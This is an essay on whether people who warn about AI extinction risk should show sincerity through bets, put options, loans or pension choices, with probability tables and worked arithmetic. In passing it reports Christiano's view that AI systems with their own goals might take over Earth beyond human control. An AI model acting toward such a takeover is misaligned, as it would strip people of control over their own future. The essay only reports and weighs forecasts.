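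Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is weak evidence of how confident he is in his best-known claim, the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader calling himself entirelyuseless described a tiny bet that fits this claim much better. By his account, he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals and the world is not destroyed. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky owes nothing. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of having to pay is less than 1 percent. To take his side on those terms, someone certain that such an AI would be built would need to be more than 99 percent sure that it would destroy the world.

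### Colbourn's €10,000

Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo had mostly donated to AI safety but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. Grilo intended to choose an animal charity.

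The break-even probability is again about 40 percent at an interest rate of 5 percent, which Grilo took from the average real return on global shares since 1900. He calculated from his own side that the bet would beat his investments if he could expect to receive at least 60 percent of the money. He expected to receive about 90 percent, and most of his doubt was presumably about whether Colbourn would pay.

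Colbourn said AGI was zero to five years away and that, if it came, the chance of doom was about 90 percent. In the comments he put the overall chance of doom at "maybe 60%" and the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50 percent. The second estimate is above 40 percent, so the bet was consistent with his stated opinion. He would have preferred a five-year term, but made an exception to secure the first bet of its kind.

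Even so, Colbourn's acceptance is weak evidence that his credence was 50 percent. He agreed that his major motive was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is", and hoped to persuade others to take the danger seriously. He also thought that a given sum would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028. Anyone who believes that should take the bet whatever their credence in extinction by 2027, since they would repay only twice what the campaign received. Colbourn probably thought the money was so urgent because he thought time was short, so the bet is some evidence that he was very worried, but it doesn't show whether his credence was 50 percent or 20 percent.

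Several readers told Colbourn he had made a bad deal, and one calculated that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. Another objected to people presenting bets they expect to lose money on as statements of belief, when they really hope to gain publicity. This makes bets less useful for finding out what people think. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, partly because he thought his investments would more than double. But he also said he would rather have bet against someone who dismissed his concerns entirely, because that would have sent a stronger signal.

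### From a refusal to a charge of insincerity

Most people who warn about AI have made no such bet. A critic who offers one and hears "no" may reason like this:

1. The speaker says that catastrophe is likely.
2. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely would expect to gain from this bet.
3. The speaker refuses it.
4. So the speaker doesn't believe what they say.

The word "likely" has to mean the same thing in both of the premises that use it. In the second, the terms of the bet determine its meaning. For Colbourn's bet with Caplan, "likely" means a probability above about 40 percent that AI will kill everyone before 2030. The argument therefore applies only to a speaker who has claimed at least that much. (Even then, it assumes that the speaker had no other reason to refuse.)

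Many speakers have claimed much less, and some have claimed no particular probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because he didn't know how worried to be and, given the stakes, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He could decline every bet in this section without contradicting this reasoning.

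Geoffrey Hinton has responded directly to the misreading. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that they were all wrong. A Chinese account of Hinton's reply, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), reports that Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. He said he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that you wouldn't get in a car if someone told you it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

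Huang had some grounds for complaint. Hinton has made real predictions, including a wrong one in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would do better within five years. Huang also objected that the extinction figure was based on neither science nor research, and Hinton more or less agrees. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years but cautioned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". But a gut feeling of 10 or 20 percent is not a prediction of extinction, and a person who has it should refuse Colbourn's terms.

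Critics sometimes change the date as well. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "within the next decade", then restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, 10 percent would mean only about 3 percent by the start of 2030. A sceptic who offered Hubinger a bet ending in 2030 would therefore not be testing his estimate.

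### What prominent speakers have claimed

The table lists public statements from 2025 and 2026, together with two surveys. The last column gives the odds at which someone with that opinion should be willing to take either side of a bet on the event, ignoring interest and the problem of collecting winnings.

| Who | Event | Probability | Period | Condition | Matching odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
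| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Near certainty, with no figure in the title | None | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques | Very heavily odds-on, if both sides call the bet off when nobody builds it |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | About 10 percent | Perhaps ten years or less | None | 9 to 1 against |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Human extinction | 10 to 20 percent | Coming decades | None | From 9 to 1 to 4 to 1 against |
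| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10 percent | Ten years | None | Shorter than 9 to 1 against |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25 percent | None | None | 3 to 1 against |
| Bengio | Potential risks from AI | None | None | None | None |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10 percent than 1 | One year | None | Roughly 9 to 1 against |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 50 percent | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | Evens |
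| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5 percent (median) | 100 years | None | 19 to 1 against |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25 percent (median) | Before 2100 | None | 3 to 1 against |

None of these is an unconditional claim that AI will probably kill everyone by a particular date. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest, but their claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, and it gives no date. On the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Their survival did not count against the claim, because nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

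Hinton's figure for September comes from a BBC interview in which, as Semafor reports, he called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate". According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also said that nobody knows how to make such an estimate, that 1 percent would be silly, and that the danger might now be ten years away or less. This sounds like an imprecise credence with a lower limit above 1 percent. He could refuse both sides of a bet at 9 to 1, but he should accept a bet on extinction at 200 to 1 if there were a way to pay him.

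Amodei's 25 percent estimate isn't tied to a date and covers outcomes besides extinction. *On AI Doom* notes that he calls himself an optimist because his figure is so low. That is reasonable, since he thinks things are three times as likely not to go that badly.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, has spoken more about what officials should do with the evidence than about probabilities. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he says that the report, which makes no specific recommendations, leaves the next step to policymakers. That statement doesn't imply a probability, so a sceptic who wants one from Bengio would have to ask him for it.

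The surveys cover different groups. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they worried about extinction. The 59 people who answered in February 2026 were attending a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, so most had presumably long believed that the danger was serious. Even among them the median was well below one half, although individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question they were asked combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so their answers can't determine the right odds for a bet on extinction alone. One respondent, for example, put extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment much more likely.

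### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano has gone further than most. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with the point he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would control Earth, as humans do now, and that nobody could stop them. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but he thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might sharply slow or stop development.

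A week later, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. These statements are consistent, because a 50 percent chance over three years corresponds to a steady risk of about 21 percent a year, which is significantly more than 10 percent.

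Other people summarized his claim less carefully. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is slightly more exact than he was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition but omits the three years, giving a 50 percent chance that "things end disastrously" if people press ahead as fast as they can. Wells quotes him at length, but under a subtitle stating that AI will probably kill most of us.

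Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die, but the most likely cause of death can be less likely than all the others combined. Heart disease, for example, is the most common cause of death among Americans, yet most Americans die of something else. He also thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, which allows for a takeover that most people survive. A critic who had read only the subtitle would think he had predicted mass death, and might take his refusal to bet on extinction as an admission that he didn't believe it.

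If Caplan offered him Colbourn's terms, the deadline would be about right, since three years from November 2026 is close to the start of 2030. But the bet is on extinction and is not conditional on how fast AI is developed. To compare his opinion with the break-even probability, we would also need the overall risk of takeover and the share of takeovers that kill everyone before the deadline. Suppose there is an even chance that governments slow AI down, and that a slowdown would cut the risk of takeover from 50 percent to 20. The overall risk of takeover is then 35 percent. If one takeover in three kills everyone before the deadline, the risk of extinction is about 12 percent, far too low for him to accept the bet. In the other two-thirds of takeovers, he would owe Caplan $500 even though AI had taken over.

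A fairer offer would use his own definition. The sceptic could pay him now and ask for repayment only if humans are still in charge in three years. If governments have slowed development in the meantime, the bet would be cancelled and both sides would return to where they started. At an interest rate of 5 percent, he should be willing to take $100 and repay up to about $232. They would still have to agree on who decides whether humans are in charge, and settling that might be difficult if humans had lost control.

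### Where the demand is fair

A speaker has to say something like what Colbourn told Grilo before a critic can reasonably demand a doubling bet. If AGI is certain to arrive within five years and has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone soon afterward, the chance of extinction within about five years is close to 90 percent. At 5 percent interest, a five-year bet that doubles the money breaks even at a 36 percent chance of extinction. Even if Colbourn thought AGI had only a 50 percent chance of arriving and doing its damage within five years, his credence in extinction would be 45 percent, and he should accept the bet.

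The exact interest rate matters much less here than it does for the researcher. As long as real interest rates aren't negative, nobody needs a credence above 50 percent to expect a profit from promising to repay double. So a critic who hears someone say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by the end of 2029 can offer the bet without working out the right discount rate. The speaker has claimed a far higher probability than the bet requires, and if they turn it down, the critic is entitled to ask why.

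Colbourn evidently agreed that the demand was fair. He kept a similar offer open on X for about a year before Grilo accepted it, and said he would go as high as $250,000. He had difficulty guaranteeing that he would pay, since he had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable. He offered his reputation instead, which he said was worth more to him than the money.

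## Whether fearing a small risk obliges a person to hedge against it

The researcher has never claimed anything like Colbourn's near-certainty, so she can turn down his terms without embarrassment. But a sceptic who accepts that she fears only a small risk can still ask why she hasn't spent any of her own money guarding against it. Homeowners insure against fires they think very unlikely. If AI worries her, he might say, she should have bought a hedge, which is a purchase that pays out if a feared event happens and so offsets part of the loss.

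### Cowen's case for buying puts

Tyler Cowen put this challenge to the British journalist Tom Chivers in August 2026. Chivers had written that shorting the market (betting that share prices will fall) made no sense for him. He thought AI would most likely boost the economy enormously, so he would lose the bet. He also saw a smaller but real risk that AI would kill everyone, which would make winning pointless.

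Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* that Chivers could keep his shares and add some cheap put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and an investor pays $1 for the right to sell it at 70 at any time in the next year. If the index drops to 40, she can buy at 40 and sell at 70, which leaves her $29 ahead. If it never falls below 70, she loses only her $1, whereas someone who shorts the market by selling borrowed shares loses more the higher prices go. Such a put is cheap because it pays only in a severe crash.

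Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and regarding the money as a mistaken insurance policy if nothing goes wrong. He thinks many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through a stage of great worry and catastrophe, when the owner could cash in well before everyone died. Few worried people have followed this advice, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to be so bad. He judges what people really believe by their short positions, explicit or implicit. He gives them no credit for owning AI shares, because someone who is totally wrong about AI can still expect a normal return on those.

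This is a much better challenge than an even-money bet on extinction. It allows for Chivers's boom, and people can accept it without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten excuses that Cowen had heard from effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them worry about AI. Cowen left readers to work out what was wrong with most of the excuses, but six are worth answering.

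| Excuse | What is wrong with it | What is right in it |
|---|---|---|
| Why should I have to gamble? | Someone who already faces a loss reduces their risk by hedging | Money has to be able to make up for the loss |
| I don't know when the world will end | They can buy new puts each year | Each year of waiting costs another premium |
| I can earn more by owning Nvidia | They can own Nvidia shares and puts | The puts would eat into their profits |
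| If the world doesn't end, things will be great | Then they will hardly miss the premium | Very little |
| The world may end too suddenly for me to cash in | Smaller disasters may frighten investors first | They may not |
| If the world is ending, what do I need money for? | Money is useful in a crash that people survive | It is useless once everyone is dead |

The first four are about as weak as Cowen thought. The last two are stronger and together make up the second half of Chivers's argument.

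### Whether investors would notice in time

One critic told Cowen on X that AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans began to fear a takeover. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen pointed out that the critic was a human who already feared one. He found it absurd for people to think they can see the danger coming but that nobody else, including investors, will be persuaded as incidents multiply.

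That answers the critic's exact words, but Cowen's argument requires more than other people's fear. A put pays only if share prices fall, and prices can stay high while many people are frightened. Millions of people saw Coxon's warning in September 2026, yet the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite did not peak until 6 October (Kotlikoff 2026, *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*). A fund manager who privately expects everyone to die in five years can't profit by selling today unless other investors come to share her view while there is still time to spend the money. She may also lose her job if she sells and turns out to be wrong.

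For the same reason, Cowen gives too much weight to the fact that market prices don't support predictions of doom. Prices depend on how investors expect to profit, and nobody profits from having foreseen a sudden extinction.

Markets react quickly to disasters that investors can see. As Covid spread in February and March 2020, American shares fell by about a third in five weeks, and people who had bought puts early made a lot of money. Someone who expects trouble from AI to begin like that, perhaps with an engineered disease or an attack on the banking system, should take Cowen's advice seriously.

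Podcast host Rob Wiblin raised further objections, including that it is hard to know which shares to bet against. Cowen answered that if a worrier can't tell, the risk can't be all that systemic. An index put removes the need to choose, but a danger to people isn't always a danger to shareholders. If AI systems gradually took over running companies, profits and share prices might keep rising while humans lost control of the economy, and the puts would expire worthless every year.

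### The boom and the risk

The American blogger Matthew Yglesias thinks Cowen is looking for the worry in the wrong place. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, splits the typical view of people concerned about AI safety into two claims:

1. AI's abilities will accelerate in a transformative way.
2. This has a non-trivial chance of leading to human extinction.

The second claim is the basis for their policy recommendations, but the first matters more to an investor. Most of the investment advice Yglesias has received from such people was optimistic. He bought Nvidia shares on their recommendation and did well. Some of them also advise buying large amounts of call options on share indexes, which pay off if the market rises sharply. On this view, the investors who really disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing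 for the worriers that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

His two claims explain how the researcher could own AI shares while campaigning for a slowdown. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) contains a similar idea. It reposts an essay called "The end times portfolio is long" ("long" means owning shares), which presents Cowen's test of sincerity alongside an opposite test, that people who fear AI should buy more AI shares.

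A little algebra helps to explain how fear of extinction could leave a person's investments alone. Suppose an investor puts the chance of a sudden extinction at *e*, and her savings would be worthless to her if it happened. The expected benefit of any portfolio is then

(1 − *e*) × its expected benefit if humanity survives

Raising *e* shrinks this figure by the same proportion for every portfolio, so it can't change which one is best. She should hold the same mix of shares and puts whether she thinks the chance is 5 percent or 50 percent, though a higher chance does give her less reason to save.

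This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the worriers should make a net bet on a market fall, but a weaker one to Cowen's advice to Chivers, which was to stay invested and also buy some puts. A person who expects AI to transform the economy, but isn't sure in which direction, could sensibly own both calls and puts. Whether she should buy the puts depends on how likely she thinks a crash is, and Yglesias's two claims don't settle that.

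### Prevention and compensation

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Insurance at fair odds would cost $300, but the insurer charges $450 to cover its staff and offices. The policy is in effect a bet on fire at poor odds, and the owner expects to lose $150 on it. She buys it anyway because a dollar would be worth far more to her after a fire than it is now. A sceptic who inferred her credence from the premium would get one in 667, which is too high.

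Fire insurance does nothing to stop a homeowner's house burning down. For that she needs a smoke alarm, which pays her nothing. Many people buy both, but insurance is worth having only if money would help after the loss, whereas an alarm can be worth having even if money wouldn't help.

The difference is greatest for things that money can't replace. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, worked out how a rational person would insure family photographs, good health or the life of a child. Someone who dislikes financial risk will fully insure a replaceable possession if the price is fair. They will usually buy less than full cover for an irreplaceable one, and may buy none. Insurance moves money from the future in which a person keeps the thing to the future in which they lose it. At a fair price, they should buy cover until an extra dollar would do them equal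 good in both. If losing the thing wouldn't make an extra dollar more useful, they have no reason to insure it.

Suppose a woman with $200,000 owns the only portrait of her late father. Whatever her wealth, losing the portrait would be as bad for her as losing half her money. Suppose too that her benefit from money rises with its logarithm, so each doubling of her wealth adds the same benefit. Cook and Graham solve this case in general form, and it gives the following figures.

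| What she is asked | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How much insurance would you buy at a fair price? | None |
| What would you pay to prevent a certain loss? | Up to $100,000 |
| What would fully make up for the loss? | $200,000 |
| What would you pay to cut the risk by one percentage point? | About $1,390 |

The last figure is 1 percent of $200,000 × ln 2. She would pay well over $1,000 for a slightly safer cabinet and nothing for insurance, even though the insurance is fairly priced and she loves the portrait. An insurance agent would be wrong to conclude from her refusal to buy insurance that she doesn't care about the portrait or doesn't believe a fire could happen.

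Cook and Graham give a starker example in a footnote. A household would insure each member for the income they bring in, minus what they cost to support, plus funeral expenses. A dependent child costs more than they earn, so the household's demand for insurance on the child's life would be negative, even though the parents might give almost anything to keep the child alive. Another footnote concerns a sports fan, whose bet for or against their own team may depend on how much a win matters to them, so it needn't show what they think of the odds.

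Extinction is the extreme case. Nobody could benefit from a payout afterwards, so insurance against it is worth nothing at any credence, even 99 percent. Prevention can still be worth an enormous amount, as the researcher's figures for a slowdown showed. Being unable to insure against a loss is a reason to spend more on preventing it. Cook and Graham also cite Richard Zeckhauser's example of a town that has one $10,000 fire a year and no fire insurance. The town finds it worthwhile to rent a fire engine for $12,000, but the engine would be worth only $10,000 if the townspeople could insure one another.

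So the researcher doesn't need a hedge against extinction itself. Cowen could accept this, because his puts are meant to pay out before then, in a crash that leaves people alive but short of money.

### One hedge worked through

Suppose the researcher can pay $5,000 for put options that will pay her $100,000 if share prices collapse within a year. If a dollar is worth the same to her in a crash as it is now, she breaks even on average when the chance of a crash is 5 percent, because 5 percent of $100,000 is $5,000.

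Markets can crash for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Suppose the chance of such a crash is 4 percent each year. The puts are then a slightly bad buy for someone with no fears about AI. Someone who sees a further 2 percent chance of a crash caused by an AI disaster puts the total at 6 percent, so she expects to gain $1,000 on average. If she sees only a further 0.5 percent chance, the total is 4.5 percent and she expects to lose $500.

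| Buyer | Ordinary crash | Crash caused by an AI disaster | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a boom, or an end without warning | 4 percent | 0.5 percent | Loses $500 |
| Expects serious AI accidents first | 4 percent | 2 percent | Gains $1,000 |
| Thinks AI shares are a bubble and AI is harmless | 15 percent | 0 | Gains $10,000 |

The table doesn't include the probability of extinction, and its keenest buyer, the third, doesn't fear AI at all. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff resembles that buyer in one respect. In November 2026, when the Nasdaq had fallen 8 percent from its peak, he warned that AI was about to bring down American share prices, which might not recover in his readers' lifetimes. Someone could buy puts for that reason without thinking AI would hurt anybody. Whether a person owns puts is therefore poor evidence of whether they fear extinction.

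Cowen's argument still has some force against the researcher. She puts the chance of extinction before 2030 at 6 percent, or roughly 2 percent a year. A hedge would break even for her if AI risk added 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash. It would add that much if half of her paths to extinction included a crash in time for the hedge to pay out, and Cowen thinks most of them do. She might also fear AI disasters well short of extinction, which would raise the chance of a crash further.

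Her answer should depend on what she could do with the money. If everyone died a few months after the crash, $100,000 would buy her some comfort or a last donation to a campaign, but it would probably be worth much less to her than in an ordinary life. The strongest reason to buy puts is to prepare for disasters that people survive, in which she might lose her job and most of her savings. If a dollar were then worth twice as much to her as it is now, the break-even probability would fall to 2.5 percent, and she should buy the puts even if she never thought about AI.

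Cowen also argues for buying puts on the grounds that, if the world ends suddenly, people who bought them out of savings will die without ever having lowered their standard of living, as he notes on Marginal Revolution. He is right, and this slightly lowers the expected cost of the premium. Someone who gives sudden extinction a 2 percent chance this year will miss the $5,000 in only 98 percent of cases, so her break-even point falls from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. At a 20 percent chance, it falls to 4 percent. But this assumes that she would otherwise have left the money in the bank. If she would have given it to a group working to prevent the catastrophe, she also loses whatever that gift might have achieved.

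Cowen's argument therefore holds for people who expect AI to cause a visible crash, think investors are underestimating the chance of one, and could make good use of the money afterwards. They should buy some puts or explain why not. The argument does not hold for anyone who expects a boom or an end without warning, which seems to be roughly what Chivers believes.

### Borrowing for the last years

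Caplan has a simpler test, which is whether "AI doomers" are borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He has never met one who claimed to be, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. A loan works like his prepaid bets, except that a bank provides the money up front instead of Caplan.

Suppose the researcher can borrow $10,000 at 10 percent a year and repay $13,310 after three years. If there is a 6 percent chance that nobody will be alive to repay it, her expected repayment is about $12,510, which is equivalent to borrowing at 7.8 percent. Most people who wouldn't borrow for a holiday at 10 percent wouldn't do so at 7.8 percent either.

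For someone 90 percent sure of extinction within three years, the expected repayment is only $1,331, so the loan is close to a gift. Caplan is right that such a person should find it tempting. Banks make it less tempting by requiring monthly repayments from the start and a house as security for large sums. Someone with a family might also hesitate to risk leaving them in debt, given the 10 percent chance of being wrong. And people who think they can still prevent the catastrophe may have better uses for borrowed money than enjoying themselves. Colbourn, who came nearest to passing Caplan's test, had Grilo's €10,000 paid to PauseAI.

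### Careers, donations and pensions

Sceptics can look for evidence of sincerity outside financial markets. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed AI workers who had rearranged their lives, in a report that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 republished in October 2026. One of them, a young safety researcher he calls Henry, saw about a 50 percent chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. Henry had sworn off romantic relationships to concentrate on his work, and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He also planned to use a pressurised tent and air filters to build a shelter against engineered diseases, for less than $10,000 including three years' food.

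Henry is very likely sincere, but his conduct doesn't show that he puts the danger at 50 percent. Someone who put it at 2 percent and thought research could halve it might give as much as he does, while someone who put it at 50 percent and thought nothing would help might give nothing. His shelter is more specific evidence, since it would be useful in a pandemic that left some people alive but probably not against a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead.

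Careers are uneven evidence. A safety job at an AI company can pay very well, and Yglesias counts "go get a job at Anthropic" among the tips he would have profited from. Giving money up is more telling. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

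The psychologist Paul Bloom favours testing whether people act on their predictions about AI by asking if they are saving for the future. At a festival he heard a computer science professor say there was a 99 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years or so. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

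Bloom's question was fair for that speaker. Suppose a 35-year-old puts $1,000 into a pension for 30 years at 5 percent above inflation. It grows to about $4,320. If she sees a 25 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires, its expected value is about $3,240, equivalent to a return of 4 percent. She might save a little less than her neighbours, but the difference would be too small to notice. If she puts the chance at 99 percent, the expected value is $43, and it is hard to see why she would save. She could say that the pension is for the 1 percent of cases in which she survives, but to break even she would have to want the money about 23 times as much then as now.

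Some people have passed Bloom's test. 虎嗅网 lists several AI workers who have stopped saving for retirement, and Kokotajlo said that he had less money each year than the year before. But such behavior is ambiguous. One person decided to spend their retirement savings because they expected the world to be so different by the time they were 60, and an optimist could give the same reason. The Chinese introduction to the report mentions young AI researchers who have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer. These choices may show that a person believes the first of Yglesias's two claims, but they are little evidence that the person believes the second.

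Habit and other people's opinions also weaken the link between belief and conduct. Even people who know they are dying seem to change their everyday spending surprisingly little. A campaigner who needs senators to trust her also has a reason to live conventionally. If she cashed in her pension and moved into a bunker, many of them would think she was sincere but not worth listening to.

People who feared nuclear war were in much the same position. On 12 June 1982 about a million of them marched in New York to demand an end to the arms race. Presumably very few had bet against the stock market, and most went on paying their mortgages. Hardly anyone would now call them hypocrites for that. They wanted governments to make a nuclear war less likely, and no investment would have compensated them for one. Their ordinary finances were consistent with believing that war was a serious danger, and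 equally consistent with a much milder worry. But if a speaker had told the crowd that war was certain by Christmas, it would have been reasonable to ask why he was still paying into a pension.
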